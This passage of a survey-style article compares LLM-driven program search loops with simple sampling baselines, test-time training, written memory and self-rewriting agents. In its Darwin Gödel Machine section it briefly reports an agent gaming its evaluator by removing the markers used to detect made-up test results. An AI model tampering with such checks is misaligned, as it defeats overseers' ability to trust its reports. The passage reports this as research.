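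SEDIMA partly protects against bad rewriting because it keeps the raw records and can show up to two of them with each insight. But its memory grows without limit, and Abaskohi and colleagues expect it will eventually need a way to merge and forget. Zhang and colleagues face the same problem with raw records, which soon become too long to fit in a prompt.

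## Experiments that test the search loop against simpler alternatives

Most of the experiments so far compare a search with and without a memory. Both versions still run a loop, so the comparison can't show whether the loop itself helps. A simpler control gives the model the same prompt many times, starting afresh each time, and keeps the best answer. If this does as well as the full loop on the same budget, the search's history added little.

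Novikov and colleagues ran a similar control on AlphaEvolve, and the full loop won. Experiments on other systems have given more varied results.

### Two simple baselines

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared several search systems with two methods that each fit in a single Python file. Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and gets a complete program each time. Sequential sampling generates programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt includes three programs from the previous batch and their scores. The method picks these three at random from the programs that ran without errors, regardless of score. After ten batches, it restarts without any of the earlier programs.

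They tested both methods and ShinkaEvolve on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. They gave each method a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models.

| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
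| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn, 11 points | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

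Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, so some of these results may be due to chance.

The two baselines, independent and sequential sampling, share a model, a prompt and a budget, and differ mainly in that only sequential sampling shows the model earlier programs. Sequential sampling did better on four problems and worse on two, with three ties. In a second test, on ten machine-learning competitions with 24 hours for each, it did better on seven. Seeing earlier work therefore seems to help a little. The evidence is weaker for elaborate methods of choosing which earlier work to show. AIDE, a search system built for such competitions, beat independent sampling on eight of the ten but lost to sequential sampling on six.

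Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems when each method could write only 50 programs. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve loses time by editing programs instead of rewriting them, or that its one-at-a-time search settles too early on a poor approach.

In the remaining test, the candidates were programs that direct a small language model through questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an older system called ADAS each selected the program that scored highest on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, all three programs did worse than a majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer over several attempts at each question. The programs' accuracy fell by more than 10% between the two years, compared with about 5% for the majority vote.

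Luck could account for much of the extra loss. Each program answered 30 questions three times. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of the accuracy to half a percentage point takes about 60 repetitions, so three repetitions leave it at about 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good programs would then score about 5 points above its true accuracy. A search that stores this score in its archive builds later prompts around a program that is no better than the rest.

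### What people supply before the search starts

Gideoni and colleagues found that factors the search systems in their study could not change had large effects. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for 26 circles includes expert advice, such as trying larger circles in the centre and smaller ones at the edges. ShinkaEvolve reached its published score in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem. The same advice lowered the scores of independent and sequential sampling, to 2.626 and 2.621, perhaps because its writers had tailored it to ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. If an experiment gives one system a better prompt than its rival, researchers may credit the search loop with gains that came from human knowledge in the prompt.

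The choice of set-up for the problem had an even larger effect. The uncertainty inequality limits how closely a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined. A search tries to improve the known bound by finding a function built from a standard family of polynomials. The original set-up uses the first four of these polynomials, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all used it to improve the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With this set-up, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, again for $20 each. Changing the set-up improved the bound by about 20 times as much as searching within the original one had.

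They conclude that the search space matters far more than the search algorithm. This is the only problem whose search space they enlarged. On three others they made it smaller, and the scores got worse, as expected. When they limited the radius of each circle to 0.1, for example, all three methods reportedly scored 2.514 on the 26-circle problem. The plain grid obeys this limit and scores 2.541, so the published figure may be a misprint. Still, all the methods scored almost the same each time, as one would expect if they were all reaching the best score possible for the problem as people had stated it.

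### Experiments in which the loop's parts help

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) came to a more favourable view of the loop in *CODEEVOLVE*. Their open-source system, CodeEvolve, shows the model a program, either its recent ancestors or a newly rewritten prompt, and a few other programs as inspiration. It also keeps an archive of varied programs and moves good ones between separate populations. They compared it with a plainer evolutionary loop and with a version that repeats the initial prompt and program every time. They ran each version three times with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model.

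On the 32-circle problem, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's score of 2.93794. On 26 circles, the plainer loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to catch up with the full system. Other experiments on the 32-circle problem varied individual parts of the system. It still beat AlphaEvolve's score without ancestors, but not without inspirations. It also beat that score when each population exchanged programs with its two neighbours, but fell short when the populations were isolated or all exchanged with one another. Too much exchange probably makes the populations alike.

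Assumpção and colleagues' appendix names two exceptions to their claim that the full system has the best average on every problem. CodeEvolve's best packing of 32 circles, at about 2.9396, is only 0.06% better than AlphaEvolve's. If AlphaEvolve's score is the pass mark, one version can count as a success and another as a failure even though their scores barely differ.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TurboEvolve*, compared several search loops at equal spending on the model. TurboEvolve asks the model for several different programs in one answer, and for more of them when progress stalls. It had the best score in 15 of 16 combinations of task and model, with each system scored by its best of five runs. The experiment ranks ways of running a loop, but doesn't show how any of them would compare with fresh samples.

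In a control that bears more directly on the value of context, Yang and colleagues replaced each request for several programs with separate requests for one program each. They ran it on the uncertainty inequality. Every request included the same earlier programs, and both versions tested about 798 programs per run. Joint answers averaged 0.3306 and separate requests 0.3474, where lower is better. These figures are not comparable with those of Gideoni and colleagues, because the two set-ups seem to differ. In a joint answer, the model has its first proposal in context while it writes the second, which probably makes it less likely to repeat itself. The benefit came from text a few lines old and required no lasting memory. Yang and colleagues tested this on only one task with one model.

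### How budget and task could produce the difference

The strength of the model may explain much of the disagreement. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.636 on 26 circles with Gemini 2.5 in Gideoni and colleagues' test. It averaged 2.476, below the plain grid, with Qwen3-Coder-30B in Assumpção and colleagues' comparison. A strong model can write a good optimiser in one attempt, and the optimiser then does most of the searching while the program runs. A weaker model may need to build one from partial successes.

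Suppose a budget allows 1,000 programs, and each fresh attempt has a 1 in 250 chance of solving the problem. Independent sampling will then succeed about 98% of the time, so a loop can add almost nothing. If the chance is 1 in 25,000, independent sampling succeeds only 4% of the time, and a loop that can build on partial progress may do far better. If the score doesn't reward partial progress, the loop and independent sampling will both usually fail. A loop can therefore show a clear advantage only on problems of moderate difficulty for the model, and a stronger model or a larger budget changes which problems those are.

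Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger budgets. They cite a study by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving theorems, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment. That pipeline was still a form of search, so the result also supports simple loops but provides little evidence about using no loop at all.

The controls also differ. In Assumpção and colleagues' version without evolution, as in the control for AlphaEvolve, the model is shown the same initial program each time, and a crude program might limit the model to a crude approach. In Gideoni and colleagues' independent sampling, the model writes a new program from a description, so this control may be harder to beat. No experiment described here runs both controls on the same problem.

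### An agent told to work like a scientist

A more deliberate search loop might add more than a plain one. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that writes down a hypothesis, predicts the score, changes its program, tests it, and explains any gap between the prediction and the result. It also keeps a record of what seems to work and why. Its task was to write an algorithm that finds short recurring patterns in DNA that mark where particular proteins attach. The score is the probability that the algorithm's pattern ranks a real attachment site above a decoy, so guessing would score 0.5.

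An early search produced DALE, an algorithm that scored 0.842 on data for 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool. To find out which parts of the agent were responsible, Smith ran ten versions of the loop ten times each. Most versions lacked some part of the method. The main comparison covered the first 15 programs tested in each run. For the control, Smith collected 202 single attempts, each by a fresh agent with no record of earlier ones, and calculated the expected best score from 15 attempts. The table gives average scores on the benchmark that guided the search.

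| Version | Score after 15 programs |
|---|---|
| Minimal loop: the problem and the last attempt | 0.890 |
| Full method without explaining failed predictions | 0.854 |
| Full method without the running record | 0.849 |
| Best of 15 fresh attempts | 0.846 |
| Loop with no scientific method | 0.846 |
| Full method | 0.794 |

The full method did worse than fresh attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. Smith generated two sets of fresh attempts, each with its own prompt. Seven of the ten loops failed to beat one of the sets, and only the minimal loop clearly beat both.

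Smith never collected fresh attempts with the minimal loop's short prompt, so it is unclear whether the loop won because the model saw its last attempt or because it had less to read. The experiment also had too few runs to judge individual parts of the method. With ten runs per version, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 or more. The version without the running record outperformed the full method by 0.055, which is not strong evidence that the record did harm, though nothing suggests that it helped.

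The agent's predictions are a more direct test of whether it was learning about the problem, since a better understanding should have made them more accurate over time. In the versions that made predictions, the actual score fell inside the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and this rate did not improve as the runs went on. When a prediction missed, it was usually because the agent was too optimistic.

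Smith also tested saved programs on real data for 53 proteins that had not guided this search. The best result from each of the ten versions fell between 0.857 and 0.877. The best fresh attempt scored 0.876, so the minimal loop's lead had disappeared. In one run, the score on this data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the score on the guiding benchmark kept climbing. When Smith used that benchmark to choose among fresh attempts, the highest scorer in one set also did very badly on the real data. Selecting strongly on an imperfect score can therefore cause this failure even without a loop.

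Smith concludes that the agents did not reason beyond what their model had learned in training. The held-out results fit that conclusion, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that no algorithm of this kind can score above about 0.88 on these data. If so, every method would end up in the same narrow band whether or not it had learned anything. A program from another search system reached 0.882, but two repeats of that run scored only 0.805 and 0.702. The study also covers only one problem and one model, GLM-4.7, which was well behind the best models of its time, and 15 programs give a loop little opportunity to build on its findings. DALE is still a useful algorithm, and a good example of a new result that may not have required any accumulation.

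### Repeated edits without an evaluator

A loop can only build on its history if the model keeps proposing new things. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied what a model proposes when there is no evaluator. They gave the model a program, asked for a changed version, then asked it to change that version, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, so nothing pushed the search towards better solutions.

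The programs control an agent on a grid, in a language with only 17 basic elements. One of them contains this instruction:

`IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)`

The agent turns left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise moves forward. To get the program's structure, Gurkan and colleagues replace each specific sensor, direction and action with a general label:

`IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`

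The instruction "turn right if there is a hazard on the left, otherwise do nothing" has the same structure. Putting one condition inside another, or adding a loop, would change the structure.

The experiment ran 150 chains, using 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures, so over 93% of its changes led back to a structure it had already used. The median chain had about 10 structures, and some chains ended up alternating between two programs. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, averaged about 143 structures in chains of the same length. The small language therefore does not explain the model's repetition.

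The number of structures found depended heavily on the wording of the request. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 structures over 30 repeated chains, about as many as random mutation, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 1.7. The model arguably followed the second request, since swapping "left" for "right" is a small mutation. Small mutations can still add up to large changes if they keep going in new directions, but these mostly led back to earlier programs. Requests with similar meanings could also have very different effects, so it is hard to know in advance which prompts will keep a search finding new structures.

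Most of these chains used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model. In a comparison of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 never left its first structure in some chains, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 structures. The two models that were tested both with and without reasoning explored more with it. Each model had only one chain per prompt, but the result suggests that current reasoning models may be much less prone to repetition.

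The model in these chains saw only the latest program, so its input didn't show whether it was repeating an earlier attempt. An archive could help by showing it what it has already tried, but Pelleriti and colleagues found that full search systems often restore deleted lines, which suggests that an archive doesn't solve the problem. An evaluator could also lead the model to try unfamiliar structures, or reinforce the familiar ones if they score well. And two programs with the same structure can behave very differently, so a set of programs with little structural variety may still vary in useful ways.

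### Novelty and steady improvement

Repetition would matter less if good searches did not need much novelty. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 models on eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing, equation discovery and bin packing. For each task, every model started from the same initial population. The searches produced about 72,000 candidates, and the researchers measured the novelty of each as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate.

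The share of generations that improved on the best score so far strongly predicted a search's final result, and explained about twice as much of the variation as the model's performance without a search. Successful searches tended to make frequent small improvements and to concentrate on a shrinking region of similar candidates, while weaker ones kept moving between distant regions. Average novelty did not predict the final result, but novel candidates were more likely to bring an improvement when the search was already concentrated.

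Part of this is true almost by definition. All the searches on a task started from the same best score, so one that ended higher must have improved more, and it will often have improved more frequently. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they paired models that did about equally well without a search but differed in how often their candidates improved on the parents, and let the weaker improver write some of the candidates. The more it wrote, the worse the results were on route planning and bin packing, but the effect on prompt writing was less consistent. They acknowledge that changing the model changes more than how often candidates improve on their parents.

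The study also found that the best model at answering directly was not the best at searching. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o averaged 53.3 without a search and 77.4 after one, while Mistral-24B went from 42.8 to 81.6. Refining a given solution seems to be a partly separate skill from producing one from scratch. But the size of these gains is not evidence for the loop, because the score without a search was the best of only 12 samples, while most searches produced about 300 candidates. All 15 models are old by late 2026.

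Together with the mutation chains, these results suggest that revisiting familiar solutions is harmful only when it stops the improvements. A search may make progress by repeatedly refining one good packing, or produce many novel packings without finding any worth keeping.

### What a comparison with sampling can isolate

A fair comparison between the search loop and fresh samples gives both the same model, prompt, evaluator and budget. Training and people then contribute equally to both, so any remaining advantage comes from the loop. A further comparison with sequential sampling separates the benefit of seeing earlier work from the benefit of choosing that work carefully.

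A tie is harder to interpret because the result depends on when the experiment stops. With fresh samples, the best score rises quickly at first and slowly later. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 should be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A loop that accumulates knowledge might start more slowly and overtake fresh sampling later, so a tie after 15 or 50 programs doesn't rule out accumulation. Measuring the gap at several budgets would be more informative, because it would show whether the gap widens.

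If the loop beats the simpler alternatives, that is evidence that it reuses what it finds within one search, but not that those findings transfer to other searches. These comparisons also keep the model's weights, the evaluator and the problem statement fixed, so they don't cover systems that could change those things themselves.

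## Systems that update their weights, code or tasks

In the searches described so far, only the archive and the notes change, while the model, the program that runs the loop and the problems stay as people supplied them. Newer systems also train the model on its own candidates, rewrite their own code, or write new problems to work on. Each of these changes could store knowledge gained during a search, but that knowledge may be lost when the run ends, and it may not help with any other problem.

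### Turning candidates into training data

A search produces thousands of scored programs, which suit reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*, added reinforcement learning to a search like FunSearch. Their system, EvoTune, alternates between searching and training on pairs of replies, which it builds in three steps.

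1. It takes all the replies the model gave to one prompt and divides those with working programs into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half.
2. It pairs replies from the two halves at random, and also pairs failed replies with working ones.
3. It drops pairs in which even the better program scores below a threshold.

Suppose a prompt about packing circles yields four programs that score 2.61, 2.58, 2.50 and 2.41, and a fifth that crashes. EvoTune might pair 2.61 with 2.41, 2.58 with 2.50, and the program that crashes with 2.58. It then trains the model to prefer the better program in each pair, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

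Every round of training starts from the original model and uses pairs from the whole search, so the archive, rather than the weights, is the lasting record. Gains can still build up because the trained model writes the programs that supply the next round's pairs.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains the model at every step of the search and carries the updated weights forward. At each step, the system picks 32 stored programs and asks the model for 16 edits of each. Training makes the model more likely to produce edits that score above their group's average and less likely to produce those that score below it. A reply with no edit scores −0.4, and a program whose circles overlap scores −0.1. The system also penalises copies of stored programs, since the model could otherwise get a good score by repeating the best one.

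Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, argue that ordinary reinforcement learning has the wrong goal for this purpose. It raises the average score, while a discovery needs only one excellent candidate. Their system, TTT-Discover (TTT stands for test-time training), instead maximises

J = log E[e^(βR)],

where R is a candidate's reward and β controls how much the best candidates dominate. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting from the original model, training pushes each candidate's probability up or down in proportion to e^(βR) / E[e^(βR)] − 1. The table compares this with ordinary training for three candidates, with β = 2.

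| Reward | Push when training on the average | Push in TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.65 |
| 3 | +1 | +1.60 |

Training on the average does not change the probability of the middle candidate, while TTT-Discover lowers it. TTT-Discover adjusts β during training because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one gives too weak a signal later.

### Trained models against fixed ones

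Surina and colleagues tested EvoTune on three optimisation problems with three small models, running each combination of problem and model ten times with training and ten times without. After 22,400 programs, the searches with training had found better programs in all nine combinations, measured by the average score of their top 50 on new test cases. In bin packing, where the task is to fit items into as few bins as possible, the trained models had better results after 16,000 programs than the fixed models had after 22,400. This comparison doesn't count the computation used for training. The researchers also acknowledge that improving the very best programs took careful tuning.

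Training in ThetaEvolve helped a weak model most. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the average score for packing 26 circles after 200 steps was 2.350 with training and 2.027 without. The best trained run reached only 2.523, less than the plain grid's 2.541. A model of 8 billion parameters came close to the best known packing with or without training. Wang and colleagues write that training consistently gives better results, even with fewer steps, but on the determinant problem their table shows the small model averaging 0.481 after 100 steps with training and 0.492 after 300 steps without.

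Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the effects of training and the archive separately on one task, writing fast GPU code for an operation used in protein-structure prediction. The table shows the running time, in microseconds, of the best program from each run. All four versions generated the same number of candidates.

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on stored solutions |
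|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained weights | 5,274 | 1,203 |

The archive helped a lot even without training, while training without the archive achieved almost nothing. Using both beat the best human entry of 1,371. The training objective also mattered, as ordinary training on the average score reached only 1,986 even with the archive. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues found something similar on other problems, where a model that trained while always starting from the initial program did worse than a fixed model with an archive. A model can learn little from its scores when almost every attempt from scratch is poor.

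These comparisons show that training can add to an archive, but a search could also store the same lessons as text. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the training in TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve with written memory. The model keeps one set of notes on avoiding errors and another on the ideas behind past improvements. For half of the new candidates, the model is instructed to apply one of those ideas, or a new one, to the parent program. The table combines their results with those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, all for the open model gpt-oss-120b.

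| Method | Minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover without training | 0.380945 | 1.50597 | 0.9537 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| TTT-Discover with notes instead of training | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

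OpenEvolve's figures may understate what it can do, because its long prompts often left the model no room to finish its answer.

The notes beat training in all nine comparisons, which covered both systems, three models and five problems. Liu and colleagues measured computation on three of the problems, where the notes needed about 83% to 85% less than training, counting the calls that wrote and selected them. Search with neither notes nor training beat the published result for training in two of the nine comparisons.

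Many of these margins are tiny, and Liu and colleagues took the training scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the training. Still, the results make it hard to argue that these problems require a change in the weights. Adding training to the notes gave worse results on both problems where they tried it. On the second autocorrelation inequality, the combination scored 0.9441, slightly below the 0.9448 that the same small model reached with neither notes nor training.

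### What happens to the trained model

TTT-Discover trains a model to solve one problem, at a cost of about $500. It starts the next problem from the original model, so whatever the trained model learned is lost unless a person can recover it by reading the winning program.

Several later systems train a different part but still confine the learning to one problem. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model that proposes high-level changes, while a larger model with fixed weights writes the full solutions. *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains a model that writes the harness, which is the instructions and code around the model working on the problem. Each round passes the best solution, the current harness, a short summary of experience and the updated weights to the next. *MELD* (2026) trains several research agents and the model that coordinates them within one run.

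ThetaEvolve provides the best evidence that weights trained on one problem can help with others. Wang and colleagues took the small model after 150 steps of training on circle packing, froze its weights, and used it in ordinary searches. It improved faster than the original model on circle packing. It also had a clearly better average on problems it had not trained on, and often matched or beat models that had trained on those problems.

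It is less clear what the model learned. Practice at packing circles seems unlikely to teach it much about determinants, so it probably learned something general about improving programs. Wang and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that it had only learned to produce real edits in the right format, by training the model with a reward for that alone. On the third autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, this gave an average of 1.678, no better than the 1.677 without training. But that reward was the same whether or not the program crashed, so the skill that transferred may have been writing code that runs. The trained model also came from the best of three runs, and a stronger model would have less to learn about editing code.

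A system that carried one set of weights through many problems would also have to avoid forgetting, in which new training overwrites older skills. Forgetting does not matter in TTT-Discover, because the model is not used for anything else afterwards, and EvoTune limits it by starting each round from the original model. So neither offers evidence about whether a model could keep something useful from each of fifty successive searches.

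### New abilities or likelier ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use those it already has. They usually measure this with pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass-at-k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a test has two problems and training changes the model as follows.

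| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass-at-1 | Average pass-at-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 93% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the original models did better when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

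*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion after much longer training on a wider range of tasks. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt, and it improved most where the original was weakest. Wang and colleagues used a later version as their small model in ThetaEvolve, so its gains there came after extensive reinforcement learning.

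Both findings depend on the number of attempts. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 97% of the time, so a run of failures does not prove that the model lacks the ability. Conversely, a model that gets hundreds of attempts at a question with a short numerical answer may succeed by guessing.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' control amounts to a much larger test of this kind, with 25,600 attempts. On the graphics-processor task, training without an archive did barely better than those attempts, which fits Yue and colleagues' view. With an archive, the trained model found much faster programs than the fixed one, which might suggest a new ability. On the mathematical problems, however, Liu and colleagues got equally good solutions from the fixed model by putting notes in its prompt, so for those problems, at least, the original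 model could already produce the solutions under the right conditions.

Making good steps more likely can be enough for a search to succeed. In the earlier example of a ten-step construction, each step had a 1 in 10 chance of being right. If training raises that to 1 in 5, the chance of getting all ten right at once rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 10 million. The model has no new ability at any step, but a search that was hopeless is now possible with a lot of computation.

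Training can harm a search by making one approach more likely at the expense of all the others. EvoTune uses a drift penalty that discourages the model from abandoning anything it used to write. Its searches found more programs with distinct scores than searches with fixed models did, so training does not have to narrow a search.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A system can also change the code around the model without updating the weights. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the system described in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* tests changes by experiment instead.

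The system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a fixed language model read, edit and run code. At each step, the system picks an agent from its archive, has it modify its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive. The archive keeps more than the current best agent, so a very good agent can still descend from a mediocre one.

In the 2025 technical report, the share of real software problems the system solved on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. In a control run, the original agent made all the modifications instead of the improved agents, and the best resulting agent was weaker. This is some evidence that earlier improvements helped the system make later ones. The system also exploited its evaluator. When the researchers rewarded it for no longer making up the results of tests it had not run, one agent got a perfect score by removing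 the markers used to detect made-up results.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes another agent that edits its own code to become cheaper, faster and more accurate. The paper gives compounding improvements as a reason for building such a system, but only as a hope.

### Better agents and better improvers

An agent that gets better at programming will probably also get better at modifying a programming agent, so the two skills are hard to tell apart in programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this doesn't carry over to other fields. An agent that became better at writing poetry, for example, would not necessarily become better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a handwritten procedure that it can't change to turn test results into instructions for the next modification.

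Zhang and colleagues therefore combined a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself, into one editable program they call a hyperagent. It improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine on coding. It did better than earlier self-improving systems at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, including on test tasks it had not seen.

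Zhang and colleagues then had hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics create agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents remained effective. When the researchers tested the transferred parts separately, the meta agent accounted for nearly all of the benefit. This is much better evidence than a rising benchmark score, because it measures the ability to improve agents separately from the ability to do the task. In a further experiment, improvements from one setting also accumulated as the system continued to evolve in another.

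The meta agents had acquired features such as lasting memory and a record of how well each version performed. Software engineers already use both, so the idea to add them may have come from the fixed language model's training data. Keeping them in the evolved code is still useful because a new run can start with these features instead of rediscovering them.

In the main experiments, the language model, the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement, in which each gain speeds up the next.

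Other reports of self-improvement mostly measure how well the improved agent performs. In July 2026, Weco AI, the company behind the search system AIDE, introduced AIDE², which AI Engineer describes as an outer loop that rewrites an inner research agent and selects improvements under fixed evaluation budgets. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), eight days of this search produced an agent that beat one experts had tuned by hand for two years, and Weco called the result the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works. This shows that the search found a better agent. If the new agent then ran the outer loop itself and found further improvements faster than the old one, that would be evidence of compounding.

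Schmid makes the same distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, using a cheaper example. An agent spent 17 hours and about $50 improving the harness around the model Kimi K3. With the improved harness, the model solved 79 of 89 benchmark tasks, up from 69. Schmid calls this bounded self-improvement because the report doesn't show that the updated system was better at finding its next change.

To test whether a system is getting better at improving programs, researchers could save its agents from rounds 1, 5 and 10 and give each the same starting program and the same budget. If the round-10 agent improved the program most, the system would have become better at it. A steadily rising score would not show this, because the score can keep rising even if later agents are no better at making improvements than earlier ones.

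All these systems depend on people to supply a benchmark that separates good changes from bad ones. Yang, quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), expects a self-improving loop without such a benchmark to stop after its first round. Yang also notes that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

### Changing the search strategy during a run

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, let a system rewrite the rules of its search. In their terms, a search strategy decides which stored programs the model sees and what kind of change to ask for. The options include a small refinement, a structural redesign or a change with no restrictions. EvoX uses one strategy for a tenth of the budget, then rates it by

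J = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W,

where s_start and s_end are the best scores before and after, and W is the number of candidates tested. The logarithm gives more credit for late progress, which is usually harder. A gain of 0.1 counts about five times as much from a score of 0.6 as from a score of 0.1. If progress stalls, a language model writes a new strategy after reading the earlier ones, their ratings and a summary of the archive.

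In a test on filtering noisy signals, EvoX began by choosing programs at random. After 20 candidates it switched to refining the best program, which didn't help because that program was only a moving average. At 40 it began to combine programs that were good at different things, such as smoothness and quick response, which produced the largest gain of the run, 0.119. It switched to structural redesigns at 60 and to fine adjustments at 90. Its final score was 34% higher than that of a search that kept the random strategy throughout.

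Across 172 programming problems, EvoX had a median score of 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best of three rival systems. Its lead was smaller on eight mathematical and signal-processing tasks. Liu and colleagues' table shows that with GPT-5 it had the best average on five of the eight. They write that it had the best on six, but OpenEvolve did better on the third autocorrelation inequality.

EvoX rates a strategy by the progress made under it, so it selects for the ability to improve programs more directly than the Darwin Gödel Machine does. But the history of strategies starts empty in every run, so a rule that worked well on signal filtering is not available for the next problem unless the language model generates it again. The strategies in the example are also standard techniques that would have been in the model's training data. One could test whether the history matters by replacing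 each stalled strategy with a randomly chosen textbook one. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from variety, not from learning which strategy suits which situation.

### Systems that write their own tasks

The systems above work on problems that people chose. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, also generates some of its own. As Yuksekgonul and colleagues explain, it prompts a language model for easier problems related to the one it must solve, then trains on them. These variants are meant to help it solve the original problem, and a proof checker verifies the solutions.

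Without a target problem, a system needs another way to choose tasks, since a new task isn't necessarily interesting. OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model in place of human judgment about what is interesting, which the model has learned from human writing. One model writes the code for a simulated environment and a task in it. Another compares the task with similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it seems uninteresting. A simulated robot then trains on the tasks that pass.

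*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models themselves. Its system, AC/DC, keeps one archive of models and one of tasks. It starts with several models that developers have trained from the same base model in different ways, such as for code or mathematics. To make a new model, it adds a weighted mix of two parents' differences from the base to the base itself, then slightly perturbs the result.

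A large fixed model, called the scientist, writes the tasks. If most of the current models pass a task, the scientist writes a harder version, and if most fail, it writes an easier one. For each new task, the system finds the three most similar tasks it has ever stored, and a judge model decides whether the new one is different enough to keep. The scientist must also attempt its own task to expose errors in it. If no model in the archive can solve a task, the system replaces it with its parent task.

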